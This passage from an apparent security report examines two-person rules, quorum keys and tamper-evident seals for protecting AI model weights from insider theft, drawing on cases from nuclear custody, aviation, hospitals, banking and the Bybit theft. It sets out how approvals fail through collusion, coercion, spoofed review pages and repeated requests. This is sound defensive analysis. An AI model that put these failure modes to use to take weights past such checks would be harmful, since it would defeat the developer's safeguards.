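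Their draft has a similar gap for the secure areas it calls Red Zones. It requires two authorized people to be present at all times and calls this two-person integrity, but it omits the government's requirement that each be able to detect an incorrect procedure. It also doesn't make clear whether a technician under escort counts as the second person. If he does, a custodian could be alone with someone who doesn't know what she is supposed to be doing. The draft leaves its detailed rules for custodians to a separate document, which may address some of this.

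Under Anthropic's 2023 design for a two-person rule, nobody has permanent access to critical production systems. Anyone who needs access asks a coworker for it temporarily and gives a business reason. By May 2025, Anthropic had automated this process for model weights. An employee proves their identity with a physical security key, types a justification, and gets a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic describes the second person's part as peer review but hasn't said publicly what the peer has to know or check.

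How much the approver needs to understand depends on the attacker. If a thief is using a colleague's stolen account, she can catch him by asking the colleague in person whether he sent the request, even if she doesn't know what weights are. If the colleague himself is the thief, he will say yes, and she has to judge the request on its merits. A clearance gives some assurance that she would not knowingly help him, but it doesn't show that she would recognize a malicious request.

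An approver can also know too much about how to defeat the safeguards. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) bars anyone with access to Sigma 14 secrets from any two-person team that could give access to a nuclear weapon. Those secrets cover how someone might bypass a weapon's safeguards and detonate it without authority. So the military wants team members who can recognize a wrong procedure in their own task but have not studied how to defeat the whole system.

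An AI developer could apply the same principle by keeping people who test its defences for weaknesses out of the pool of approvers. The drawback is that those people are probably the best at recognizing a disguised theft, and in a small company they may also be among the few who understand the systems. As a compromise, the developer could let them advise approvers but not approve anything themselves.

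### One export request

Suppose an engineer wants to copy a model's weights from the site where the company trained it to a second site, where his team will test it. He states which model and version he wants, where the copy will go, what the test is, how long he needs the copy and who will delete it. He also has to explain why he can't run the test by sending questions to the model where it already is, a requirement that should eliminate many requests by itself.

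Everything on the form is the engineer's own account, so the approver needs other sources. The system should show her the exact command it will run, the files and their size, and the destination as listed in the company's machine inventory. She can check the engineer's current team in the staff directory. She can also call the head of the testing project, using a number she looks up herself, and ask whether the project needs the weights. Like the matching records at Minot, a ticket the engineer wrote himself is not a second source.

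The second person's approval should cover only the command she reviewed. If it gives the engineer general access for an hour, he can copy a different model once she stops watching. Anthropic's automatic expiry limits how long an employee has access, but it is unclear from the company's description whether approval also limits what the employee can do in that time.

The approver should refuse if the destination is not in the inventory, if the engineer asks for more files than the test needs, if he has left the project, or if he discourages her from calling anyone. She should also refuse if she doesn't understand the request. This last rule is particularly useful for approvers who know little about the threat, because they then block transfers that confuse them instead of letting them through. She can ask for an explanation, but it should come from someone other than the engineer.

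The engineer may then claim that there is an emergency and no time for checks. The nuclear rules allow for emergencies but define them narrowly. The US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) lets people break the rule if an emergency immediately threatens their safety or the security of a weapon. War plan exercises don't count as emergencies. Even in an emergency, the Department of Defense manual forbids anyone to use a nuclear weapon or hand one over to a foreign unit before a valid, authenticated order arrives.

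In an emergency, a developer could similarly let anyone disconnect a machine or admit firefighters to the machine room, but still require two people to export weights or release keys. After a fire, two people would check the drives against the inventory, because the drives had been left unwatched. NIST advises organizations to consider the risks of dual authorization when an immediate response is needed to protect public safety or the environment. That might apply to a model that a hospital depends on, but the developer can prepare by keeping an encrypted copy at a backup site and having several approvers on call.

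There will be pressure for other exceptions. In its 2025 report, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. It did not say how many exceptions and bypasses there were or whether any applied to the two-person rule.

### Keys that take two people to assemble

An administrator who controls the software that runs an approval system may be able to bypass the second person. Thiergart and colleagues therefore also mention split-knowledge cryptography, in which no single person holds a complete key. In a common version, called a quorum key, a set number of people must combine their shares to recover the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

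Suppose the secret key is the number 5 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The developer picks a random number, here 3, and uses it as the slope of a line that starts at the secret:

f(x) = 5 + 3x, modulo 11

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11, so that every result is between 0 and 10. Each person gets one point on the line:

- Person 1 gets f(1) = 5 + 3 = 8.
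- Person 2 gets f(2) = 5 + 6 = 11, which leaves 0.
- Person 3 gets f(3) = 5 + 9 = 14, which leaves 3.

The developer then destroys the original key and the slope. Two points determine a line, so any two people can work out where it started:

- Persons 1 and 2 find the slope from 0 − 8 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. One step back from person 1's share gives 8 − 3 = 5.
- Persons 2 and 3 find the slope from 3 − 0 = 3. Two steps back from person 2's share gives 0 − 6 = −6, which is 5 modulo 11.
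- Persons 1 and 3 are two steps apart. The difference is 3 − 8 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11, so the slope is 6 ÷ 2 = 3. One step back from person 1's share gives 5 again.

One person alone learns nothing about the secret, because all 11 possible values remain equally likely. Person 1 knows that the line passes through 8, but a secret of 0 with a slope of 8 fits that, and so does a secret of 1 with a slope of 7. Real systems use the same method with numbers dozens of digits long, so guessing is hopeless.

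With three shares, the company can still recover the key if one person is ill or loses a share, but three pairs of people could conspire. If any two of five people could recover the key, there would be ten such pairs. Requiring three of the five would force a thief to find two accomplices, and the company could still recover the key with two people absent.

Splitting a key into shares works mathematically even if the people holding them don't know what the key opens, but someone who hands over a share whenever a colleague asks provides no more protection than someone who approves every request. Once two people have combined their shares, the complete key also exists on some machine, and whoever controls that machine can copy the key and use it without the quorum from then on. Some systems avoid this by having each person's device do part of the calculation with its own share, so the complete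 key is never in one place.

Quorum keys are best for rare operations, such as restoring a backup or setting up a new site. A model in service needs its weights readable on the chips all the time, and staff can't assemble a quorum every time a server restarts.

### The chance of a catch

The chance that an approver catches a bad request is the chance that she examines it times the chance that she recognizes it as bad if she examines it. The numbers here are illustrative. An approver who examines 90% of requests and recognizes 90% of the bad ones she examines catches 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of bad requests. One who examines 30% and recognizes 20% of the bad ones she examines catches 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%.

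If only one of the two factors improved, the weaker approver would still miss most bad requests. She would catch 20% if she examined every request but still recognized only 20% of the bad ones, and 30% if she could recognize every bad request but still examined only 30%. A manager can require her to open every request and measure how long she spends on it, but that will not teach her to recognize a theft.

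Even with a second approver, most bad requests can go uncaught. Suppose two approvers each examine 90% of requests and recognize 20% of the bad ones they examine, so that each alone catches 18%. If their successes are independent, the chance that at least one catches a bad request is 1 − (0.82 × 0.82), or about 33%.

But people who had the same training are unlikely to be independent. Suppose both approvers know only one warning sign, a destination outside the company, and it appears in 20% of bad requests. The other 80% look normal to both of them. The second approver helps only by examining some of the requests that the first one skipped, which raises the share of bad requests caught from 18% to 19.8%, and adding more approvers with the same training can't raise it above 20%.

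Adding a second approver can make things worse if each relies on the other to check, as people did at Minot. Suppose sharing the job makes each approver examine only 60% of requests instead of 90%. The chance that at least one looks is then 1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 84%, and together they catch 0.84 × 0.2, or about 17%, slightly less than one approver did alone.

It is better to choose approvers who know different things. A colleague from the project can tell whether the test needs the weights, and a security engineer can tell whether the destination is safe. If each examines 90% of requests and can recognize a different 20% of the bad ones, together they catch 36% of the bad requests.

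Anthropic said in 2025 that it was using its model Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. This saves time, but two people who rely on the same model's summary of a change may both miss whatever the summary leaves out.

### Collusion and rotation

The formula assumes that the approver is honest. Bunn and Sagan cite a database from a 1990 RAND study in which conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes. They also cite a survey of nuclear security experts in which most considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of several insiders working together. Yet in 1998 a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons plants tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, possibly enough for a bomb.

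The 10% figure is a share of known crimes, so it doesn't show how likely any two employees are to conspire or how thieves would respond to a two-person rule. Some who would have acted alone might recruit a partner, while others might give up.

Even if no thieves changed their plans in response, a good two-person rule would make conspiracies a larger share of successful thefts. Suppose there are 100 attempted thefts, 90 by individuals and ten by pairs who can approve each other's requests. An approver who catches 81% of bad requests stops about 73 of the 90 individuals and none of the pairs. Ten of the 27 successful thefts, or 37%, are then conspiracies. The rule still prevents almost three-quarters of the attempted thefts, but other controls have to stop the pairs.

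Thieves can defeat a two-person rule by coercing both people, as they allegedly did with two managers in the 2004 Northern Bank robbery. Guards are a risky choice for the second person. Bunn and Sagan report that guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities in one database.

NIST suggests that organizations consider rotating dual authorization duties to make collusion harder. If the system picks an approver at random from ten people and one of them is an accomplice, a thief has a 10% chance of getting her. If he keeps cancelling the request and trying again, his chance of getting her at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The system should therefore send a repeated request back to the same approver and flag requesters who cancel often. A published rota would be worse than random selection, because the thief could wait for her shift.

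Rotation can also make even an honest approver's judgment less reliable. Someone from a distant team is less likely to be the engineer's friend, but also less likely to know that his project ended last month. The pool should therefore consist of people who know the work well enough to judge the request, even if that makes it smaller. A bigger pool would also give more people power over the weights. The Department of Defense limits the number of people in a nuclear operation to the minimum the work allows.

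### Rank and delay

Neither the NIST text on dual authorization nor the SL5 guidance that supplements it mentions the relative rank of the two people. But an approver may recognize a bad request and still approve it because it comes from her manager. Even an approver who recognizes 81% of bad requests would stop only about 40% of them if she refused half of those she recognized.

A two-person rule is weak if employees can choose who approves their requests. A dishonest employee could pick a subordinate whose promotion he decides, or whichever coworker asks the fewest questions. The system should assign an approver outside the requester's chain of command, and no executive should be able to overturn a refusal alone. Senior staff make poor approvers if they are too busy to read what they sign.

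An approver who gets 40 requests a day and spends ten minutes reading each one needs six hours and 40 minutes, which is most of a working day. Temporary access adds more requests because people have to ask again each time it expires.

Honest requests will also far outnumber bad ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attempted theft and a careful approver mistakenly refuses 1% of the honest ones. She will delay about 100 honest requests for every attempted theft she has a chance to stop. She could easily conclude from experience that refusing is always a mistake.

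The best way to reduce delay is to have fewer requests. Thiergart and colleagues would allow only tested and cryptographically signed code to run on systems with direct access to the weights, and would ban interactive coding there. Researchers could then run an approved program many times without anyone handing them the weights. Code reviewers would take on some of the work, and they too would have to know what a theft might look like. But the approvers would see far fewer export requests and could spend ten minutes on each.

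## How two-person rules have worked in weapons custody, aviation, hospitals and finance

Military code keys are probably the closest older equivalent of model weights. A key list is a sheet of settings for a cipher machine, and anyone with a copy can read the messages those settings protect. A spy can photograph the list and put it back, so nothing is missing.

### The key lists John Walker sold

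In 1967 John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, went to the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to sell keys regularly. He brought the next month's settings for a machine called the KL-47. According to USNI News (2014), the KGB's station chief compared their markings with papers from another spy and saw that they were genuine. According to the CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*, Walker went on selling key material until he retired from the navy in 1976. He also recruited a friend, Jerry Whitworth, who had similar access. The FBI arrested them in 1985. By the FBI's count, reported by WRVO (2014), Walker had supplied secrets for more than 17 years and compromised at least a million classified messages.

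The navy's audits could only detect missing lists, and Walker's were still in the safe. In her master's thesis at the US Army Command and General Staff College, Major Laura Heath studied one of the systems he betrayed. Her abstract, which the blog Whitecaps (2005) reprinted, concluded that the auditing methods could not, "even in theory", detect illicit copying. She also blamed cursory background investigations and the number of people with access. The FBI caught Walker because his former wife reported him.

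Two-person integrity directly addresses this kind of theft. *Two-Person Integrity*, a training text on code material, extends the rule to the safe, which must have two combination locks, and nobody may know both combinations. The U.S. Air Force's *Communications Security (COMSEC)* applies two-person integrity to all Top Secret keys and to the equipment that generates them.

It is less clear how much of this was a response to Walker. The first measures the navy announced, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage*, were to reduce the number of people with access and to search briefcases at random. A commenter on Schneier (2005), a security blog, remembered that code material required two-person control after the arrest and that this became "a scheduling nightmare". That is one man's memory, but the complaint is believable, because a safe that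 needs two people can't be opened on a night shift with only one.

After the arrests, the Pentagon also set up the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices. Its report, *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), proposed that nobody should work alone where Top Secret material was in use or stored, although senior officials could grant waivers. For copying, the commission gave the military a choice of designated clerks, control over the keys to the copying room, or a second person in the room.

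That second person would not have needed to understand ciphers, the KL-47 or the KGB. She would only have needed to know that nobody may photograph a key list, and to be willing to report a colleague with a camera. Physical two-person rules work better than dual authorization when staff do not understand the threat, because a forbidden act often looks wrong to anyone in the room. A technician who pulls a drive out of a rack and puts it in his bag would often look wrong too, but an engineer typing a copy command would not.

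The commission also wanted special controls on people with access to codes. Its chairman, retired general Richard Stilwell, told reporters that such a programme might have deterred the spies or exposed them sooner (Guidry, 1985, *Codes Protected Poorly, Pentagon Panel Warns*). But the Pentagon had run an earlier version until 1975, in which people with access signed statements acknowledging their special responsibility, and Walker spied through its last eight years. The new version would add the possibility of a lie detector test, which might have worried him more.

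### The server rooms at the NSA

After Edward Snowden's leak in 2013, the US National Security Agency (NSA) drew up 40 measures to make another leak harder. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven of them, including two-person access to data centres and machine rooms. The public version is heavily redacted (FCW, *Watchdog*, 2017), but much of the result can still be read.

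Auditors visited four sites, read records and tried to get into server racks. They found that staff followed consistent procedures for authorizing people to enter the rooms. But at three sites, in Texas, Utah and North Carolina, they saw unlocked racks and unsecured equipment. The agency had no guidance on managing keys and did not sufficiently oversee the people and equipment inside the rooms.

The redactions hide what each member of a pair was supposed to watch for, so the audit cannot show how often a second person missed something. It does show how much an organization's account of its controls can differ from its practice. In June 2015 the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40 measures. A year later the Department of Defense Inspector General judged that the agency had effectively implemented two of the seven measures audited and partly implemented two others, one of which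 was two-person access.

One of the remaining three was a promise to cut the number of data transfer agents, the staff allowed to move data with removable media. The NSA didn't know how many it had, because it kept the list by hand and the file had become corrupted in the months before the leak. It made everyone reapply, received fewer requests than its unsupported estimate of the old total, and recorded the difference as a reduction. The number of agents then rose for the next 12 months.

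The NSA's deputy chief information officer told the auditors that the agency had cared more about acting than about assessing specific risks. In its formal reply, the agency cited urgency and called its progress "a good news story". Both accounts can be true. After a theft, an AI developer would be under similar pressure to announce a two-person rule for its machine rooms before it had established who holds the rack keys.

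### A flight attendant in the cockpit

On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, locked him out and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Three days later the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines keep at least two crew members in the cockpit at all times. Only one of them had to be a pilot, so a flight attendant usually came in when one pilot went to the toilet.

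The attendant could see the instruments but had no training in reading them. French investigators found that on the previous flight that morning, the co-pilot had set the target altitude to 100 feet several times while alone, apparently as a rehearsal. An attendant would probably have seen only a pilot turning a knob. But she would have understood that something was wrong if the captain pounded on the door. Letting him in would have taken courage more than knowledge of flying, and she could have done it unless the co-pilot stopped her by force.

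Even a qualified second pilot may not be able to stop the other from crashing the aircraft. On EgyptAir flight 990 in 1999, the captain returned to the cockpit during the dive and tried to pull the aircraft up. American investigators attributed the crash, which killed 217 people, to the relief first officer's control inputs, while Egyptian authorities blamed a mechanical fault. If the Americans were right, the captain knew that something was badly wrong but had only seconds to act.

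A two-person rule also gives no protection when staff don't follow it. In 2013 the captain of LAM flight 470, a Mozambican airliner, crashed it in Namibia after the first officer left for the toilet, killing all 33 people on board. Namibian investigators listed as a contributing factor that the crew had left one person alone in the cockpit, against company procedure.

In 2016 the European agency softened its recommendation and let each airline decide after assessing its own risks. German airlines dropped the rule the following year. They argued that it did not improve safety and created new risks, since the cockpit door was open longer and more often while an attendant and a pilot changed places. The rule also gave many more employees a routine reason to be in a locked cockpit with a single pilot.

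This reasoning is plausible, because pilots very rarely crash aircraft on purpose, while the cockpit door has to open on almost every long flight. But nobody can measure either risk well, and the airlines that made the judgment were also inconvenienced by the rule. Their objection would carry less weight in a machine room, where bringing in a second person does not expose the room to a cabin full of strangers.

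### Double-checking on the ward

Hospitals provide the best measurements of what a second person adds, because nurses give thousands of doses and make mistakes often enough to count. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug, dose and patient without being told the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second all or part of the answer, and the second confirms it.

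Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers follow 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then looked for errors by comparing the observers' notes with the medical records. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses:

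| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double-check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double-check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

These nurses would have scored well on a count of signatures. But where the policy required double-checking, it had no statistically significant association with fewer or less serious errors. The study included only 36 independent checks, so it provides almost no evidence about whether those work. It does suggest that the kind of check people tend to do when a rule requires a second signature adds little.

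Nurses also double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy did not require it. The odds of an error were about 29% lower for those doses than for the ones that a single nurse checked. Perhaps nurses asked for a second check when they saw a reason to worry, and the colleague then paid attention. Or careful nurses may both ask for more checks and make fewer errors. An observational study can't fully separate these explanations, but this is the closest that any of these fields comes to evidence that a check works better when the people doing it understand why it is needed.

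*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that two people make fewer errors than one. Few of the studies distinguished independent checks from primed ones. Westbrook and colleagues found that each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours for every thousand doses.

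These results concern honest mistakes, so they are weak evidence of how well a second nurse would catch a colleague who was stealing. But an approver who reads an engineer's explanation before looking at his command is making a primed check. To make the check independent, the system could first show her the command and the destination and ask what she thinks the transfer is for. She would see the engineer's stated reason only after answering.

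Some two-person rules require the second person only to witness a disposal. Hospitals use them for leftover opioids, and a nurse who wants to keep the drug needs a colleague who will sign without watching. The American military also required two witnesses to sign a certificate whenever someone destroyed a Top Secret document, but the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices found that many parts of the Defense Department neither followed nor enforced this rule. A witness could just as easily sign a destruction certificate for a drive of model weights without watching anyone destroy it.

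### Letters that never reached the books

Banks call their version of the two-person rule maker-checker. One employee, the maker, enters a transaction, and another, the checker, has to approve it before the bank sends it.

In February 2018 Punjab National Bank, one of India's largest state-owned banks, disclosed a fraud of about $1.8 billion, later estimated at around $2 billion, at a branch in Mumbai. Indian investigators alleged that a deputy manager had for years issued unauthorized guarantees for companies linked to the jeweller Nirav Modi, who has denied wrongdoing. Foreign branches of other banks lent money based on those guarantees. Investigators arrested the deputy manager and a junior clerk at the branch.

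The guarantees went out over SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to send each other instructions. Punjab National Bank had not connected SWIFT to the system that held its accounts, so the deputy manager could send a guarantee without entering it in the books. Anyone who reviewed the books therefore found nothing suspicious. A second person could have caught the fraud by comparing the SWIFT messages with the accounts, but even an honest junior clerk is poorly placed to demand that comparison from a deputy manager.

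The scheme collapsed after the deputy manager retired. In January 2018 representatives of the companies asked his successor for new guarantees, and he asked for the usual collateral. They said they had never had to provide any. To notice the problem, the successor needed only to know what a guarantee required and to have no history with the customers. The case is a good argument for regularly moving people out of sensitive posts, including those who approve access to weights.

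### What the Bybit signers saw

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept a large reserve of ether in a wallet that needed several people's signatures. On 21 February 2025 the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet. The instruction they signed replaced the code controlling the reserve. Thieves then took about $1.5 billion in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, which the FBI blamed on North Korea.

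The thieves had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the wallet software, and used it to alter the web page on which Bybit's signers reviewed transactions. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who was one of the signers, said everyone saw the correct destination on a page with the correct web address. Each signer then approved the transaction on a separate hardware device. These devices should have provided a second source, but they displayed the transaction's technical data in a form that people could not readily interpret, so the signers were doing what the industry calls blind signing.

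More signers would not have helped, because they would all have looked at the same false page and then at the same unreadable data. The signers were not careless in any ordinary sense, and they surely knew that thieves wanted the money, but they had no practical way to find out what they were signing. A signer who decoded the data on a separate computer with different software would have seen that it wasn't a transfer.

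A developer that builds a convenient approval page for weight exports creates the same weakness. Whoever controls the page can make it show "evaluation copy to the test cluster" while the command sends the files somewhere else. At least one approver should see the command, in words she can understand, through a system the export team does not maintain. A thief could still steal the weights, but he would have to control both systems.

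### Two managers and their families

In December 2004 thieves stole about £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, where opening the vault required two managers. According to Bunn and Sagan, the thieves came to the managers' homes dressed as policemen, took their families hostage and made the two men help with the robbery. Both managers understood what was happening, and they opened the vault together as the rule required.

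Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, and a court acquitted him. To an outsider, two frightened people following instructions look much like two conspirators, and an employee may have to prove that he was coerced.

Bunn and Sagan cite a 1980 RAND study of major crimes which found that coercion of this kind frequently succeeds. Training seems unlikely to change that. An employee whose child is a hostage will do what the thieves want if he can, and few employers would ask him not to. It helps to limit what he can do. A time lock on the vault or a cap on how much cash could leave in a day would have made the managers less useful to the thieves. An approver can also have a covert way to signal duress, but she may be too afraid to use it. At an AI developer, a thief would have less reason to threaten two approvers if their approvals could not release the weights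 quickly.

### Whether more guards mean more security

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan argued that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure, for three reasons. Each new guard might be an insider. Guards who share responsibility may leave the work to one another. Managers who feel safer because of the extra guards may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

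Indira Gandhi's assassination fits the first reason. Her security service added guards at her residence after death threats in 1984, and Bunn and Sagan note that one of her two killers was among them. But the other was a long-serving bodyguard and a favourite of hers, so the old arrangement was not safe either.

The older, opposite view is that an organization can be more reliable than any of its parts if the parts back each other up, as the political scientist Martin Landau argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts described how crews on American aircraft carriers watch and correct one another during flight operations. Those crews know each other's work and see dozens of landings a day, whereas a guard at a nuclear site may go a whole career without seeing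 an attempted theft.

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear whether each additional person can cause harm alone. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each employee has a 1% chance of being willing to steal, independently of the others. The chance that a group contains enough thieves depends on its size and on how many of them a theft requires:

| Size of group | At least one thief | At least two thieves |
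|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 20 people | 18.2% | 1.7% |

If any one person can take the weights, doubling the group from ten to 20 people nearly doubles the risk of theft, which is Sagan's point. Requiring two people cuts the risk by more than 90% in either group, but doubling the group then roughly quadruples the remaining risk, because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of people. These figures assume that an honest second person always stops a thief, which overstates the rule's benefit. But two thieves in a group of 20 may never find out about each other, and the figures understate the benefit by leaving this out.

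So a developer should readily add people who can only refuse, but be reluctant to add people who can open something. In practice, the same person often has both powers. For example, an escort who can veto a technician's work usually has a badge that opens the room.

An incident in October 2023 showed that an extra trusted person in the cockpit can be a danger, and that colleagues can stop him. An off-duty pilot was riding in the spare cockpit seat of a Horizon Air flight, as airlines allow, when he tried to pull the handles that shut down the engines. The two pilots on duty knew immediately what the handles did, and they stopped him and got him out of the cockpit.

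### Cases in which the second person made the difference

The Horizon pilots are among the few people known to have stopped an insider because they were present. The first officer of JetBlue flight 191 is another. In March 2012, his captain became incoherent on the way to Las Vegas, and the first officer recognized the danger because he knew how a captain normally behaves. When the captain left the cockpit, the first officer locked the door, let in an off-duty captain to help, and diverted to Amarillo. The captain was ill and had no plan to steal or destroy anything, but he had full authority over the aircraft and had become dangerous.

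In finance, a second reader prevented part of the theft from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. Hackers using the bank's own SWIFT access ordered transfers of nearly a billion dollars from its account in New York. They stole $81 million through the Philippines, but a $20 million payment to Sri Lanka failed after an intermediary bank queried the recipient's name, in which the thieves had misspelled "foundation". Whoever raised the query had to notice the mistake and be willing to hold up a large payment over it, but did not need to know that a robbery was under way.

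Indirect evidence also comes from insiders who waited until they were alone. Leonid Smirnov, who worked at the Luch plant near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. According to Camp and Williams, in *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, he took small amounts while his colleagues were out of the room. Glenn Michael Souther, a navy reservist who spied for the Soviet Union in the 1980s, came to work at unusual hours, when others were less likely to notice. Nobody at his office recorded who came and went, and Camp and Williams think a two-person rule could have helped. The Germanwings co-pilot also acted only after the captain had left.

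These men evidently thought a witness would be a problem. Smirnov's colleagues did not suspect him, but he still avoided stealing in front of them. While they were present, they protected the uranium without knowing it. This is the strongest evidence that a physical two-person rule can work with people who don't know what it is for. It also shows why leaving for five minutes matters, which such people are unlikely to realize.

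Records rarely show when a two-person rule has worked. A thief who gives up because he would need a partner leaves no trace. An approver who refuses a malicious request may never learn that it was malicious, because the engineer who made it can say he picked the wrong model by mistake. If the company does suspect him, it has reasons to dismiss him quietly. Few failures become public either. The most thorough account of nuclear and radiological insiders that Camp and Williams knew of contained seven cases.

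Lists of failures cannot show how often two-person rules fail, because they don't include the total number of attempts. Twenty known failures could have come from 20 attempts or 2,000. The lists do show how the rules fail, which is more useful to someone designing such a rule.

### Which failures an explanation would cure

A two-person rule can fail because the second person is absent, doesn't pay attention, doesn't understand what she sees, is deceived, or is coerced. Telling staff about the threat helps with some of these much more than with others:

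| Failure | Example | Would explaining the threat help? |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | Smirnov's colleagues left the room | Yes, if staff are free to stay; a thin night shift needs more people |
| Inattention | Nurses confirmed answers they had already been given | Somewhat; fatigue and repetition remain |
| Incomprehension | A flight attendant could not have read the altitude setting | Only together with training in the task |
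| Deception | Bybit's signers saw a false page | Little, unless staff also have an independent way to check |
| Coercion | The Northern Bank managers opened the vault | Hardly at all |

Absence is the easiest problem to fix. Staff who think the second person is a formality will leave for coffee, but they may wait for a replacement if they have heard about Smirnov. The explanation can be short and needs no technical detail.

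The hospital results offer some hope of reducing inattention, since the checks that nurses chose to make were associated with fewer errors. But the crews at Minot skipped payload checks, which shows that people can know an object is dangerous and still not look at it. An approver who has read 200 honest requests will probably skim the next one, however well someone explained the threat beforehand.

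Explaining the threat is most likely to fall short when the second person doesn't understand the work they are watching. Telling a flight attendant that a pilot may want to crash the aircraft doesn't teach her to read the instruments. A guard can understand the threat from foreign spies and still not know whether a technician should be attaching a cable to a particular port. He needs to learn what normal work looks like, which takes longer than a briefing.

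Deception and coercion also work on people who understand the threat. Staff who know about Bybit may insist on a second display, but this helps only if the company has one. Explaining coercion to employees helps mostly beforehand, by persuading them to accept delays and limits they would otherwise resent.

Collusion is a separate problem, because the second person is an accomplice. At Elektrokhimpribor, a Russian plant, a group that included the director of isotope production and the deputy head of finance diverted 5 to 10% of an isotope solution and topped up the rest with distilled water. Some of their co-workers knew and, according to Camp and Williams, excused the thefts by saying there was no other way to make money.

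## Choosing, applying and inspecting tamper-evident seals

A tamper-evident seal is meant to reveal whether someone opened a server rack while no second person was there to watch. It works only if somebody later inspects it and can tell an untouched seal from one that a thief has opened and closed again.

An AI developer could use seals in at least four places:

| What to seal | What the seal could reveal | What it could not reveal |
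|---|---|---|
| Server racks | Someone opened the door between authorized visits | What a technician did during an authorized visit |
| Drives in transit | Someone opened the case on the way | Whether they copied the drive or swapped it |
| Accelerators (the chips that train and run models) arriving from a supplier or going for repair | Someone opened the package on the way | What happened inside the factory or the repair shop |
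| Backup media | Someone reached the drives in storage | When it happened, if inspections are a year apart |

Seals are most useful when someone inspects them before the weights are at risk. A developer can reject an accelerator with a suspicious seal before loading weights onto it. If someone has opened the case around a drive that holds weights, they may already have a copy, and the weights are safe only if the drive was encrypted. Even then, inspecting the seal could keep staff from connecting a drive that someone has tampered with.

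The NIST catalogue has two relevant controls. SR-9 calls for a tamper protection programme, and its enhancement, SR-9(1), extends that programme from a system's design to its disposal. SR-10 calls for inspecting chosen components for tampering at random, at set intervals, or when something such as changed packaging suggests a need. Neither control mentions seals or specifies what an inspector needs to know.

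For SR-10, Thiergart and colleagues add that developers should inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with techniques such as X-rays and electrical tests. They also recommend testing a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to check, for example, that the chips reject unsigned firmware. Under SR-9(1), they warn that an attacker who modifies a chip during manufacture can bypass every other safeguard. A seal that the factory fits after the modification would be intact, so inspecting it would not reveal the change.

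### Hardware that erases its keys

A passive seal, such as a strip of tape or a loop of cable, needs no power. It has to preserve the evidence of an opening until someone inspects it, which gives a thief time to hide that evidence or replace the seal. *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues) proposes electronic seals that store a secret when staff fit them and erase it as soon as they detect an opening. An inspector checks whether the secret is still there.

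The Time Trap, a prototype seal that cost $8 in parts, sits inside the container. Every minute it calculates a new two-letter code from a secret key. When it detects an opening, it erases the key within microseconds and permanently displays the time and the code for that minute. An inspector who opens an untouched container at 3:10 sees "3:10" and a code that headquarters can confirm. If someone opened the container the night before, the display shows the time of that opening instead. The intruder could fake a display reading "3:10", but without the key would have to guess the code. Each letter is one of 13 possibilities, so the chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 169.

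This inspector doesn't need to be good at spotting scratches. He also can't claim to have inspected a seal without looking at it, because nobody tells him the code in advance.

Thiergart and colleagues apply a similar idea to accelerators. Weights have to be unencrypted while a chip computes with them, so their draft calls for tamper protection wherever confidential data is unencrypted. They suggest that the hardware could erase sensitive data when it detects tampering. If a device erases the only key to its stored weights in time, a thief who opens it can't read them, whether or not staff understand the protection.

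However, staff can switch off a seal that erases an accelerator's keys when it detects tampering. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that no electronic seal can reliably distinguish a failed battery from tampering. An accelerator that erased its keys because of a weak battery would interrupt a model in service. Engineers who saw this as a fault might ask to disable the feature, much as the Russian institute switched off its monitor on Thursdays.

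The argument for electronic seals of this kind comes from their designers. In a later talk, *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, Johnston and Warner listed unsolved problems, including battery life and uncertain false-alarm rates, and said that these seals require more work than most users currently put in.

### A seal is not a lock

A lock delays an intruder, while a seal leaves evidence of one. Roger Johnston, who led teams that tested security devices at two American national laboratories, Los Alamos and Argonne, has spent much of his career explaining this difference. He and Warner argue that a seal is no better than its "use protocol", meaning everything that people do with it from manufacture to disposal. Someone who thinks a seal is a weak lock can make a mistake at every step:

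| Step | What that person does | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Buys the strongest seal | It may be hard to break but show little sign of opening |
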